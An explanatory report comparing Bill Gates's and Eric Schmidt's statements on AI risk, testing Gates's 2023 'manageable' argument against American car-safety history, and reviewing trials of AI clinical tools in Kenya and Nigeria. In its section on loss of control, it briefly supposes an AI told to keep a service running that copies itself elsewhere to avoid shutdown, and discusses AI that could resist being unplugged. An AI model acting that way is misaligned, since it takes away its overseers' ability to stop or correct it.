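# Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt on the risks of AI, compared with the executives now in charge

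## Who are Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, and which AI risks are in question?

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and ran it for its first 25 years. Eric Schmidt ran Google for the decade in which it grew from a start-up into one of the world's most powerful companies. Both now speak often in public about artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that used to need a human mind, such as writing, programming and analysis. Both have said that AI could cause a catastrophe and also, at different times and in different terms, that people can keep it under control. Neither runs a company that builds the most advanced systems. The executives who do include the heads of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

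### Bill Gates

Gates was Microsoft's chief executive from its founding in 1975 until January 2000, when he handed daily management to Steve Ballmer, as CNNfn's *Microsoft promotes Ballmer* (2000) reported. He remained chairman and became chief software architect. Microsoft (2020) dates the end of his day-to-day role to 27 June 2008, when he turned to the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, the charity through which he works on global health and development. He stepped down as chairman on 4 February 2014 and left the board on 13 March 2020. Gates has been out of the top job for longer than he held it, but when he left the board he stayed on as technology adviser to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

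In a March 2023 essay, which the human-resources association SHRM reprinted as *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates wrote that he had been meeting the OpenAI team since 2016. Microsoft first invested in the company three years later. In mid-2022 he challenged the team to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for university credit, without training it on the specific questions. He chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as recall. Gates expected the work to take two or three years. According to GeekWire, OpenAI finished in a few months, and its model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right.

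In *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit*, an August 2026 interview for the New York Times, Weise recounts three occasions on which technology stunned Gates. The first was in 1980, when he saw the graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons. The second was a demonstration that OpenAI's leaders gave at his house in 2022, and the third came in 2026 with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Gates had already watched the technology at close range for years when he called the risks of AI manageable in 2023, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain his later change of tone.

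### Eric Schmidt

Schmidt came to Google in 2001 from the software company Novell. He was Google's chief executive and chairman from 2001 to 2011, according to the *About Eric* page of his website. He remained chairman until 2015, then served as executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, until 2018 and as its technical adviser until 2020. In that period, Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based.

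Gates moved from software into health, while Schmidt moved into national security. In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the President on what AI meant for American defence. Schmidt chaired the 15-member body until it dissolved in October 2021. That month he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that continues much the same work and that he still chairs. Its declared purpose is to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness in AI and other technologies, which is relevant context for Schmidt's comments about slowing development.

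Schmidt still runs a company. The rocket maker Relativity Space lists him on its *Leadership* page as executive chairman and chief executive. He took over in March 2025 after buying a controlling stake. Bloomberg's *A Rocket Maker Burned Through Cash, Then Eric Schmidt Swooped In* (2025) put his new funding at nearly $800 million, citing a person familiar with the matter. In June 2026, NASA picked the company as a partner for an upcoming Mars orbiter mission, according to Scientific American's *Ex-Google CEO’s Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission* (2026).

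Relativity does not build AI models, so Schmidt does not have to decide what to train and when to release it, as the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic do. But he owns roughly 1% of Anthropic, according to *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026), and he still includes himself when he talks about the AI industry. TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* opens with his remark, "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits."

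### What kind of AI, and what kind of harm

Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than the chatbots people first met in 2022, and three terms come up constantly.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive work. For example, a single system that could do an accountant's job one week and a software engineer's the next, as well as a competent employee, would qualify. Definitions vary, and in his March 2023 essay Gates used the term for software that can learn any task or subject.

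Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose a system could find in an afternoon a new class of antibiotics that would take the world's pharmacologists ten years to find. If it were equally far ahead in law, engineering and military planning, it would be superintelligent.

Recursive self-improvement is one way AI might get from one to the other. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. For instance, a model devises a cheaper way to train models, its makers use the method to train a successor, and the successor finds an improvement that the older model would have missed. A programming assistant that only saves engineers typing does not qualify, because people still supply the ideas. Schmidt's best-known warning is about this loop. Confino (2024), in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when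 AI starts to self-improve*, quotes him telling ABC News that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it."

In a review of *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI and biotechnology, Gates named three risks: economic disruption, the difficulty of keeping AI systems in line with human interests, and the extra power that AI gives to bad actors. BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The 'Three Main Risks'* reproduces the passage. This report adds conflict between states because it is one of Schmidt's concerns.

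Misuse is harm that people do intentionally with AI, which gives them skills they lacked. Gates's usual example is biological. In a January 2026 letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he ranked the danger of a non-government group designing a bioweapon with open-source AI above that of a natural pandemic. Much of the worry comes from the AI being open-source, since anyone can download and alter such a model and its developer cannot recall it. Misuse also includes using AI to attack power grids and other computer-run infrastructure.

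Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. This can happen without anyone wanting to cause harm. For example, a system told to keep a service running at all costs might work out that a shutdown would interrupt the service and copy itself to another machine before the engineers can act. Schmidt had this kind of risk in mind in the ABC interview. Being ready to unplug a system is of little use if it can counteract the attempt, so Schmidt thinks people must make sure that it cannot, Confino reports.

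Job loss follows when AI works as its buyers intended, without any criminal use or malfunction. In remarks reported by Fore, Schmidt guessed in October 2026 that a company with 10,000 employees has "a couple of thousand people who you don't need", and he advised managers to find a legal and humane way to let them go. Gates expects something similar and is far more alarmed by it. Earlier machines displaced workers from one industry at a time, and other industries could hire them. Gates told Weise that AI will spread across the whole economy and leave little room for that. In the January letter, he had already predicted that the effect on jobs would grow over the next five years, and Pringle (2026) quotes him urging governments to use 2026 to prepare.

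Conflict between states can take the form of AI weapons. GeekWire's summary of Gates's August 2026 essay lists among his fears governments killing without a human involved in the decision. Conflict can also arise from the race to build powerful AI first, if a country that expects to lose would rather attack its rival's project than wait. Schmidt focuses on this risk more than Gates does. He told a San Francisco conference in October 2026 that China had narrowed the gap with the United States from one or two years to about six months. China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026) reports that he also said China was not an enemy of the United States and the competition was not zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Even so, a six-month lead leaves the United States little time for caution.

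These categories overlap. A government in a hurry may skip the tests that would have revealed a control problem, and a firm that gives its model away to win market share may also be giving it to terrorists. But the risks need very different remedies. An off switch would not help a clerk who has lost their job, and a tax on AI use, which Gates favours as a way to slow the replacement of workers and pay for their support, would not stop a pathogen. Anyone who calls "the risks of AI" manageable is therefore making several predictions, only some of which may come true.

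### Existing, manageable, managed

Readers can also misunderstand nearly everything Gates and Schmidt have said if they confuse three claims: that a risk exists, that people can manage it, and that people are managing it. For example, a town may lie on a flood plain, and engineers may know how to build a levee that would protect it, but the council may not yet have ordered the work.

Gates's best-known statement on AI risk claims only that the risks exist and can be managed. "The risks are real, but I am optimistic that they can be managed," he wrote in July 2023, in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'*. Managing a risk, in this sense, means using law, institutions and technology to keep it within tolerable bounds, not eliminating it. The risks of flying, for example, are managed even though aeroplanes still crash.

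Three years later, Gates wrote that "right now we are not preparing for" the move into an AI-driven economy, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI and the future of humanity* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body* reports that he said no plan exists to ease the transition and asked for an international organisation to supply one. These statements don't appear to contradict the 2023 essay, since he can believe that a danger is real and controllable and also that hardly anybody is controlling it.

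Each claim also requires different evidence. Tests of what AI systems can do, and records of what they have done, bear on whether a risk exists. Showing that a risk is manageable requires a mechanism that would work, or a precedent close enough to be informative. Gates relied on precedent in 2023. Boston Global Forum's *Bill Gates* reprints his statement that the best reason for confidence is that "we have done it before." Whether anyone is managing the risk now is a more straightforward question, which depends on what laws are in force, who inspects the models and what happens to a company that fails inspection.

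Whether a risk is manageable also depends on how much time there is. If AI improves faster than governments can act, a risk they could have contained in 2023 may be beyond their control by 2028. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) describes Gates's complaint that the technology is advancing faster than governments and society are preparing for it. If people fail to manage a risk for long enough, their failure becomes evidence that they cannot manage it, at least not in the time they have.

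Schmidt's remark about the plug needs to be read with the same care. "In theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug," he said in 2024. He treated the danger as real and suggested what a safeguard might look like, but he did not assure listeners that anyone is in position to pull the plug.

### The main statements, 2015 to 2026

- January 2015: Gates, answering questions on Reddit, sides with those who worry about superintelligence.
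- March 2021: Schmidt's commission publishes its final report, which finds the United States unprepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era.
- March 2023: Gates, in *The Age of AI Has Begun*, ranks AI with the graphical user interface.
- May 2023: Schmidt calls AI an existential risk, by which he means that many people could be harmed or killed.
- May 2023: Gates signs the extinction statement, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
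- 11 July 2023: Gates calls the risks real but manageable, in an essay that Henshall (2023) covered in *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI*.
- 15 December 2024: Schmidt tells ABC News that people should think seriously about unplugging AI that can improve itself.
- March 2025: Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction, a form of deterrence by threat of sabotage.
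- April 2025: Schmidt describes a "San Francisco consensus" among AI developers that superintelligence is a few years away.
- January 2026: Gates warns of bioterrorism with open-source AI.
- July 2026: Schmidt joins more than 200 economists and technology leaders, 16 of them Nobel laureates, in a warning about AI and the economy, which Sunil (2026) reported in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*.
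- 26 August 2026: Gates writes that AI will be either the greatest equalizer ever invented or "the worst source of injustice", as Axios reports.
- September 2026: Several sitting chief executives of AI companies call for slower development.
- 22 October 2026: Schmidt puts China about six months behind the United States and says the two should cooperate.

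## Why did Gates argue in 2023 that AI's risks are manageable?

Gates thought AI's risks were manageable because people had managed the risks of earlier technologies. In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, published on 11 July 2023, six weeks after he signed the extinction statement, he discussed five worries about AI that he kept hearing, many of which he shared. He compared most of them to problems caused by older technologies and suggested remedies for all of them. His best-known example is the car. The first crash came soon after the first cars, he wrote, and instead of banning cars, people introduced speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and drink-driving laws.

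### The five risks

Gates's first worry was that people could spread misinformation with deepfakes, fake audio or video that seems real. He imagined a parent getting a message in their child's voice asking for $1,000 within ten minutes, and a fake video of a candidate robbing a bank going viral on the morning of an election. People fell for emails from a supposed Nigerian prince promising a fortune in return for a credit card number for years before most of them learned to be suspicious. Gates expected them to become as wary of deepfakes, with help from detection software of the kind that Intel and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were working on. He also wanted laws to settle which deepfakes are legal and how to label them. He didn't expect complete success, because forgers would find a way around each detector and someone would then have to build a better one.

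Gates argued that AI would help both sides of a cyberattack, because hackers and the security teams who write patches both look for software flaws by trial and error. He wanted the defenders to have the better tools first. For the same reason, he opposed the temporary pause in AI development that Elon Musk and others had called for in spring 2023. Criminals would keep building AI tools, as would anyone who wanted to use AI to design a nuclear weapon or a bioterror attack, so the people trying to stop them had to keep up.

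Gates also feared that governments would race each other to build cyberweapons. He cited the nuclear non-proliferation regime, the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, as a precedent for managing this risk. He acknowledged its faults but credited it with preventing the all-out nuclear war that his generation grew up fearing. He suggested that governments consider a global body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

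Gates compared AI's effect on jobs to that of the personal computer. Word processors permanently changed office work without abolishing it, and employers and staff adapted. He expected AI's effect to be at least as large as the PC's but less dramatic than the Industrial Revolution's. He thought governments and businesses would have to retrain some workers, and that the demand for people who teach, nurse or look after the elderly would never go away. He has since given up the PC comparison. By August 2026, as Axios reported, he thought AI would matter more than virtually any earlier technological change.

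Gates had no historical precedent for AI systems that make things up or repeat the prejudices in their training text, so he compared them to a person. Someone who notices that they tend to assume doctors are men can correct for it, and he thought developers could build models that do the same. He disagreed with researchers who believed that fabrication was inherent in the technology, and pointed to OpenAI's work on the problem. He also cited research on bias by the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States. Until such research succeeded, users would have to check the systems' output.

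The last worry was that pupils would let AI write their essays and never learn to write. When calculators spread in the 1970s and 1980s, some maths teachers feared that pupils would not learn basic arithmetic, while others used them to concentrate on the thinking behind it. Gates wanted teachers to follow the second group with AI, for example by generating an article and having the class check its facts. He was less confident that every pupil would gain. The software of the time mostly suited those who were already motivated, and he left developers to work out how to interest the rest.

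### From five cases to one argument

Three ideas recur in these cases. Many of AI's problems have happened before in some form, AI itself can help with many of them, and legislators will need to adapt old laws and pass new ones, as they did when fraud moved online. Together with what Gates wrote at the beginning and end of the essay, they make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Cars, computers, the internet and nuclear weapons all brought serious new dangers.
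2. People kept those dangers within tolerable bounds through laws, institutions, better engineering and new habits.
3. The dangers of AI resemble the earlier ones in the respects that made those controllable.
4. People also have a tool they lacked before, because AI can help to spot fakes and fix security flaws.
5. So people can probably keep the risks of AI within tolerable bounds, if they act quickly.

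Gates argued from experience, so his premises could all be true and his conclusion still false. He did not claim certainty. He wrote that there were "more reasons than not to be optimistic", which would be consistent with putting the chance of success at 60%.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Gates never quite asserted. He wrote that *many* of the problems have a precedent, so some may not. That gap hardly matters if those few are mild, but if one of them is the danger that could kill the most people, the argument omits the case it most needed to address. The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks because, by Gates's own account, AI helps attackers as well as defenders. It supports his conclusion only if the defenders stay ahead.

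### How long did it take to make cars safer?

The car is a fair test of Gates's argument because he chose the example himself and the United States has kept good records of it. By 1913 motor vehicles were killing about 4,200 Americans a year, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. States brought in speed limits and driving licences fairly early. But systematic work on safety began only in the 1960s, according to *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a short history by the CDC, the American public health agency. In 1966, after the death rate had risen for five years running, Congress passed two acts that allowed the federal government to set standards for cars and roads. Within two years seat belts and padded dashboards were mandatory, according to the National Safety Council's *Deaths by Cause*.

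However, only about 11% of Americans wore their seat belts in 1981. The first state laws requiring seat belt use came in 1984, and by 1997 the figure was 68%, the CDC found.

The yearly federal counts add up to roughly 1.5 million deaths from 1899 to the end of 1966, and about 840,000 more by the end of 1983, just before the first belt-use laws. An earlier CDC report gives a consensus estimate that seat belts cut the risk of death by 40% to 50%, so the delay led to a great many deaths. Better rules would not have saved everyone, since many of the dead were pedestrians or motorcyclists and some crashes kill people even when they wear belts.

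The usual measure of road safety is deaths per 100 million miles driven. The rates below come from the National Safety Council, the federal Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the CDC and *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report by the transport research group TRIP. Their counting methods differ slightly, but not enough to affect the trend.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles | Rules at the time | Source |
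|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 18.65 | No federal standards for cars | National Safety Council |
| 1965 | 5.3 | Congress about to act | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| 1975 | 3.4 | Belts mandatory in new cars, but no state makes people wear them | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| 1985 | 2.5 | First belt-use laws a year old | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| 1997 | 1.7 | About two thirds of people wear belts | CDC |
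| 2025 | 1.10 | Nearly every state has a belt-use law | TRIP |

If Americans had died on the roads at the 1965 rate per mile in 2025, around 175,000 people would have been killed. The actual toll was 36,640. The rate fell further in the first half of 2026, to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

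Federal rules explain only part of the decline. The rate had already dropped by about 70% between 1923 and 1965, when there were no federal standards for cars. PBS attributes the long decline to better brakes, lights, tyres and highway design as well as to belts and airbags. This supports Gates's argument in one way, because it shows that a society can make a technology much safer while its national legislature does very little. But people also drove far more as driving got safer, and PBS notes that the death rate per head of population was almost exactly the same in 1997 as in 1921.

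Gates compared the AI of 2023 to the time "before speed limits and seat belts". The dangers of the car did prove manageable, but car crashes killed about 1.5 million people in the United States between 1913 and the time Congress acted. If the comparison holds, people will eventually manage AI's risks, but it gives little indication of how much harm AI will do first.

### Three objections

Gates picked his own examples, and most of them are technologies that people did get under control. A fair sample would include some that they didn't, such as fossil fuels. Nobody has yet stopped the warming they cause, a problem Gates has worked on for years. Gates himself mentions one failure in the essay, the decline of American manufacturing jobs, as the sort of disruption governments and businesses should avoid this time.

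There is also a survivorship bias that a wider choice of examples would not fix. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to write about it, so anyone who looks back will always find that people survived, whether the dangers were small or humanity was lucky.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a forecast has to start somewhere. In *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum concedes that a human extinction rate of zero is only mild comfort but maintains that estimates should begin there. In *Existential Risk?*, the AI researcher and teacher Ng (2023) adds that people have greeted each new technology with a predictable moral panic, such as the fears that lifts would cause brain fever and that the car, the "devil wagon", would destroy the world. This is a reason to discount alarm that has nothing else behind it, but it is weaker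 evidence about AI in particular, because a collection of false alarms leaves out the alarms that proved justified. Even the fear of cars was partly justified, since they have killed about four million Americans, though they did not destroy the world.

A second objection is that some failures leave no chance to try again. Road safety improved because people could study crashes and change the next car, road or law. That works as long as each failure harms only a small part of society. An engineered pathogen that spreads worldwide, or an AI system that nobody can stop, might do so much damage that nobody could apply the lesson.

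Gates's nuclear example is the best answer to this, because it shows that people can sometimes act before the worst occurs. Governments negotiated treaties and sent out inspectors without waiting for a nuclear war, and no such war has happened. But they had seen what the bomb did to two cities, so they had a very clear idea of what to prevent. Bombs also require uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to produce and which inspectors can weigh and count, whereas anyone who gets hold of a trained AI model's files can copy them.

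Others deny that the danger is of this kind. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that catastrophe is more likely to come from flawed, not very intelligent systems than from superintelligent ones, and that much research already goes into fixing such flaws. Its example is the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, a simple program that sets off bombs under specified conditions. The example is awkward as an answer to the objection, because nobody in the film gets a second try either.

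AI is also changing faster than cars did. Congress took more than half a century to act on car safety, but the car of 1966 was still recognisably the same kind of machine as the car of 1926, and a rule about brakes did not go out of date in a year. Gates accepted in the essay that AI was changing too quickly for anyone to be clear about what would come next. Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, goes further in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He writes that developers are racing towards systems smarter than people without a reliable way to make those systems' goals compatible with human ones. If he is right, the history of seat belts is no guide, because the method of control has to exist before the system does.

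Much of the delay in making cars safer was political, which supports Gates's argument. Manufacturers were fitting seat belts within two years of Congress acting, and death rates were falling by 1970 at the latest, according to the CDC. Legislators can act quickly if they want to, and Gates urged them to do so.

Gates also rejected the best-known proposal for giving security teams more time. The open letter that Musk signed called for a six-month halt to work on anything more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Gates objected that criminals would not stop, which was not a very good reason. Security teams would have kept the tools they already had, and ordinary criminals would mostly have had to wait too, because they could not have trained a more powerful model on their own in six months. The argument is stronger for foreign governments, some of which might have carried on.

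### What critics said, and what the essay left out

Journalists mostly treated the essay as reassurance. Kelly's *Bill Gates says AI risks are real but nothing we can’t handle*, written for CNN, said Gates sounded less worried than some other Silicon Valley executives. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) described him as dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity. Pringle also recalled Musk's comment on an earlier Gates essay about AI: "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is." Musk gave no supporting argument there, and by July 2023 he had started his own AI company.

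Henshall (2023), in *Why Bill Gates Isn't Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, was more specific about what Gates left out. Gates discussed bias in AI systems but not the working conditions of the people who help make them, such as the outsourced workers in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour on a contract for OpenAI. He also didn't mention the legal disputes over training data, although the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors had just sued OpenAI and Meta over the use of their books. Henshall also noted that Gates still owned a stake in Microsoft, one of OpenAI's biggest investors. Leaving out labour conditions and copyright doesn't weaken the argument from precedent, because both problems have a long history and Gates could have added them to his list without changing his conclusion.

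Gates gave superintelligence about 100 of the essay's 2,900 words. He wrote that he was "not dealing with" AI that can learn any subject or task, which he said might arrive in a decade or a century. He asked what would happen if such a system set its own goals, what would happen if those goals conflicted with humanity's, and whether people should build it at all, but he moved on to deepfakes without answering. Pringle's summary went too far because Gates had set these fears aside, not dismissed them.

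Gates was partly to blame for the confusion, because he opened his essay with an assurance about superintelligence that he never supported. In the first paragraph he asked three questions, about jobs, elections, and a future AI that decides it doesn't need humans and wants to get rid of them. He called all three fair and wrote that there was good reason to think people could deal with them, because they had controlled new threats before. A few paragraphs later he excluded the third question from the discussion. His precedents, such as cars and calculators, would have been little help in answering it, because they have no aims of their own.

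Mowshowitz (2023), who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, reviewed Gates's essay in *AI #20*, a weekly newsletter on AI. He agreed with Gates's optimism about each of the everyday risks and called the case for it detailed and well considered. But he stressed that Gates, who signed the extinction statement, was talking only about AI below a critical threshold of capability. The review suggests that in 2023 an optimist and a pessimist could agree about almost everything in the essay and still disagree about whether AI was safe to build.

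Gates set superintelligence aside because he thought long-term risks should not distract people from immediate ones. In his March essay, he had accepted that a machine might come to see humans as a threat, but thought the problem no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier, before the latest advances. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) defends similar priorities because researchers have limited resources and other harms are more pressing. That may be a sensible way to divide the work, but it gives no reason to think the long-term risks are manageable.

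## How much do health and development gains count in Gates's judgement?

Gates has spent much of his fortune trying to stop young children dying from causes medicine can already prevent. In his January 2026 letter, which Fortune published as *Read Bill Gates’s 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026), he wrote that 4.8 million children under five died in 2025, up from 4.6 million in 2024. It was the first rise this century, and he blamed cuts in aid from rich countries.

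Somebody who works on that problem will count delay as a harm. If a new tool would prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, about 4,000 more children die for each month it is delayed. The loss is easy to overlook because the children would have died of the same diseases if nobody had invented the tool.

In Rwanda in July 2026, Gates argued that Africa should get AI from the early stages of its development, because bringing it in only after richer countries had benefited would deepen health inequalities, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). His argument is about who gets AI first, and doesn't imply that laboratories should build more powerful models sooner. By August he was ambivalent about speed. He wrote in an essay extracted as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026) that he had always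 wanted innovation to go faster, but that AI's benefits and problems were arriving together.

### What Gates expects AI to do in poor countries

Gates expects AI to make up for some of the shortage of trained staff in clinics. "Many people in those countries never get to see a doctor," he wrote in March 2023, in a passage that PC Gamer quoted, and he thought AI would make the health workers they do see more productive. By January 2026 he hoped AI would give every patient and health worker good medical advice at any hour. He admitted that developers still had to make the technology more reliable and make sure that doctors and nurses could check and overrule it.

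Gates expects the fastest results in farming. Most farmers in low-income countries get no dependable weather forecasts or advice on seeds, soil and animal disease. He thinks AI will soon give them better advice than the richest farmers get today, and that their harvests will grow significantly as a result.

In schools, he wants AI to free teachers to work with pupils one-on-one or in small groups. He describes a tutoring program that explains an idea when the pupil first meets it, then later withholds the answer so the pupil has to work it out. He is less sure of the outcome in education. The same essay cites a preliminary study that linked heavier use of AI to weaker critical thinking, especially among the young.

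Gates doesn't expect companies to deliver any of these gains to poor people on their own. He thinks governments and charities will have to pay for much of the work, and he runs one of the largest charities in the world.

### The Gates Foundation's AI programmes

In September 2026 the foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Its support for all causes totaled more than $8 billion in 2024, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), so AI would take up about 6% of a budget that size each year. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, expects the sum to grow, but he told Bishop that efficiency gains from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

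The best-known project is Horizon 1000, a pilot with OpenAI announced in January 2026. The partners aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). The tools will help staff register patients, decide who needs care first, arrange referrals and follow-up, and look up medical information in local languages. GeekWire reports a budget of up to $50 million, or at most $50,000 per clinic, provided partly as technology and technical support instead of cash. Neither partner seems to have published results yet.

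Rwanda has already lost one digital health service because it depended on a single company. Babylon Health, a British firm, stopped operating there in 2023 when it collapsed financially, according to *IyàwóBench* (2026), a paper on testing AI triage in Nigeria. OpenAI is much larger, but a clinic that reorganises its work around a donated tool still needs to know who will pay for it after 2028.

The foundation also works with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In May 2026 the two committed $200 million over four years to health, life sciences, education and economic mobility, in the United States and abroad. The foundation supplies grants, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic supplies staff time and credits for using Claude (Quartz, 2026). The largest share will go to health in poorer countries, and the plans include work on vaccines and disease forecasting.

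### What have studies in African clinics found?

There is a strong case for trying such tools. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better decisions by health staff could have saved some of these patients.

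Most of the evidence comes from Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for about three years, see most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to get comments on a patient's notes. The second version checks the notes as the clinician works and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

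A panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from the first version, which Penda's staff used in 2024. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of the tool's advice on managing patients agreed with local guidelines. But 115 responses, or 7.8%, contained harmful recommendations, and clinicians adopted 67 of those at least in part. In 118 cases, the tool helped to deal with a risk already present in the clinician's notes. Some errors reflected a lack of local context, such as treating a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal although Nairobi lies about 1,800 metres above sea level. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

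The second version did better. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors.

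Ratings based on notes can overstate improvements in care. A clinician whose software prompts for missing details will write fuller notes, which look like better medicine whether or not the patient gets better treatment.

The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues therefore measured patient outcomes. It ran from April to July 2025 in 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, having a missed diagnosis or dying. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

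Those percentages make the tool look slightly harmful, probably because the two groups drew their patients unevenly from the 16 clinics. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI Consult cut the odds of failure by 23%. The plausible range was from a 45% cut to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show that patients benefited. It was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but not a modest improvement. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans, and the model cost about four cents per patient.

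The tool has probably helped some people a great deal. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Nairobi clinician who found an infant's heart defect with the tool's help and believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. Such cases may be too rare to change the result of a trial.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to distrust ratings based only on notes. Health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, drafted a care plan for each patient and revised it after reading an AI model's comments. A doctor then examined the same patient and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of the 660 visits. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined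 the patients saw little or no improvement.

The tool didn't clearly improve laboratory testing either. Its advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the useful ones. This is worrying because Gates's plan depends on staff overruling the AI when it is wrong.

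The Gates Foundation helped to pay for the Nigerian study and funded the Kenyan trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The foundation deserves credit for funding research that could reflect badly on its own programmes, and the disappointing results are easier to trust for that reason.

None of this research shows whether AI reduces child deaths. Only about 23% of the patients in the Kenyan trial's main analysis were under five, and six people of any age died. The researchers excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, some of whom would have been among the most likely to die. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. Penda's clinics are also urban and well run, so the tool might do more good or more harm in a rural clinic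 with less supervision.

### What would a year's delay cost?

This calculation is illustrative and isn't Gates's own. Suppose AI tools, once in use everywhere, would prevent 5% of the 4.8 million child deaths Gates gives for 2025.

1. 5% of 4.8 million is 240,000, so a year's delay would cost 240,000 children their lives.
2. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and 240,000 is roughly 0.003% of them, or one in 35,000.
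3. A 0.003% chance of killing everyone would also cost about 240,000 lives on average.

If only the expected number of deaths matters, a year's delay is therefore as bad as a 0.003% risk of human extinction. The 5% is a guess that the Kenyan trial neither supports nor rules out. At 1%, the equivalent risk would be 0.0006%, and at 20%, about 0.012%.

Delay looks terrible in the first step, but it looks well worthwhile in the third to anyone who takes extinction seriously. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a year of extra safety work would remove a hundredth of that risk. The delay would then save about 830,000 lives on average and lose 240,000. Someone who opposes it on these grounds has to believe either that the risk is tiny or that waiting would hardly reduce it. The second belief isn't absurd, because less careful developers might carry on during the delay.

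The calculation leaves out the adults AI might save, better harvests and new cures, all of which make delay more harmful. Young children who die also lose more years of life than the average person would in an extinction, which might raise the equivalent risk by half. But the calculation also leaves out everyone who would be born in future if humanity survived, and counting even a few generations of them makes a small risk of extinction far worse. It also omits the harm AI could do without killing everyone, such as helping someone to start a pandemic, which might fall hardest on the same poor countries.

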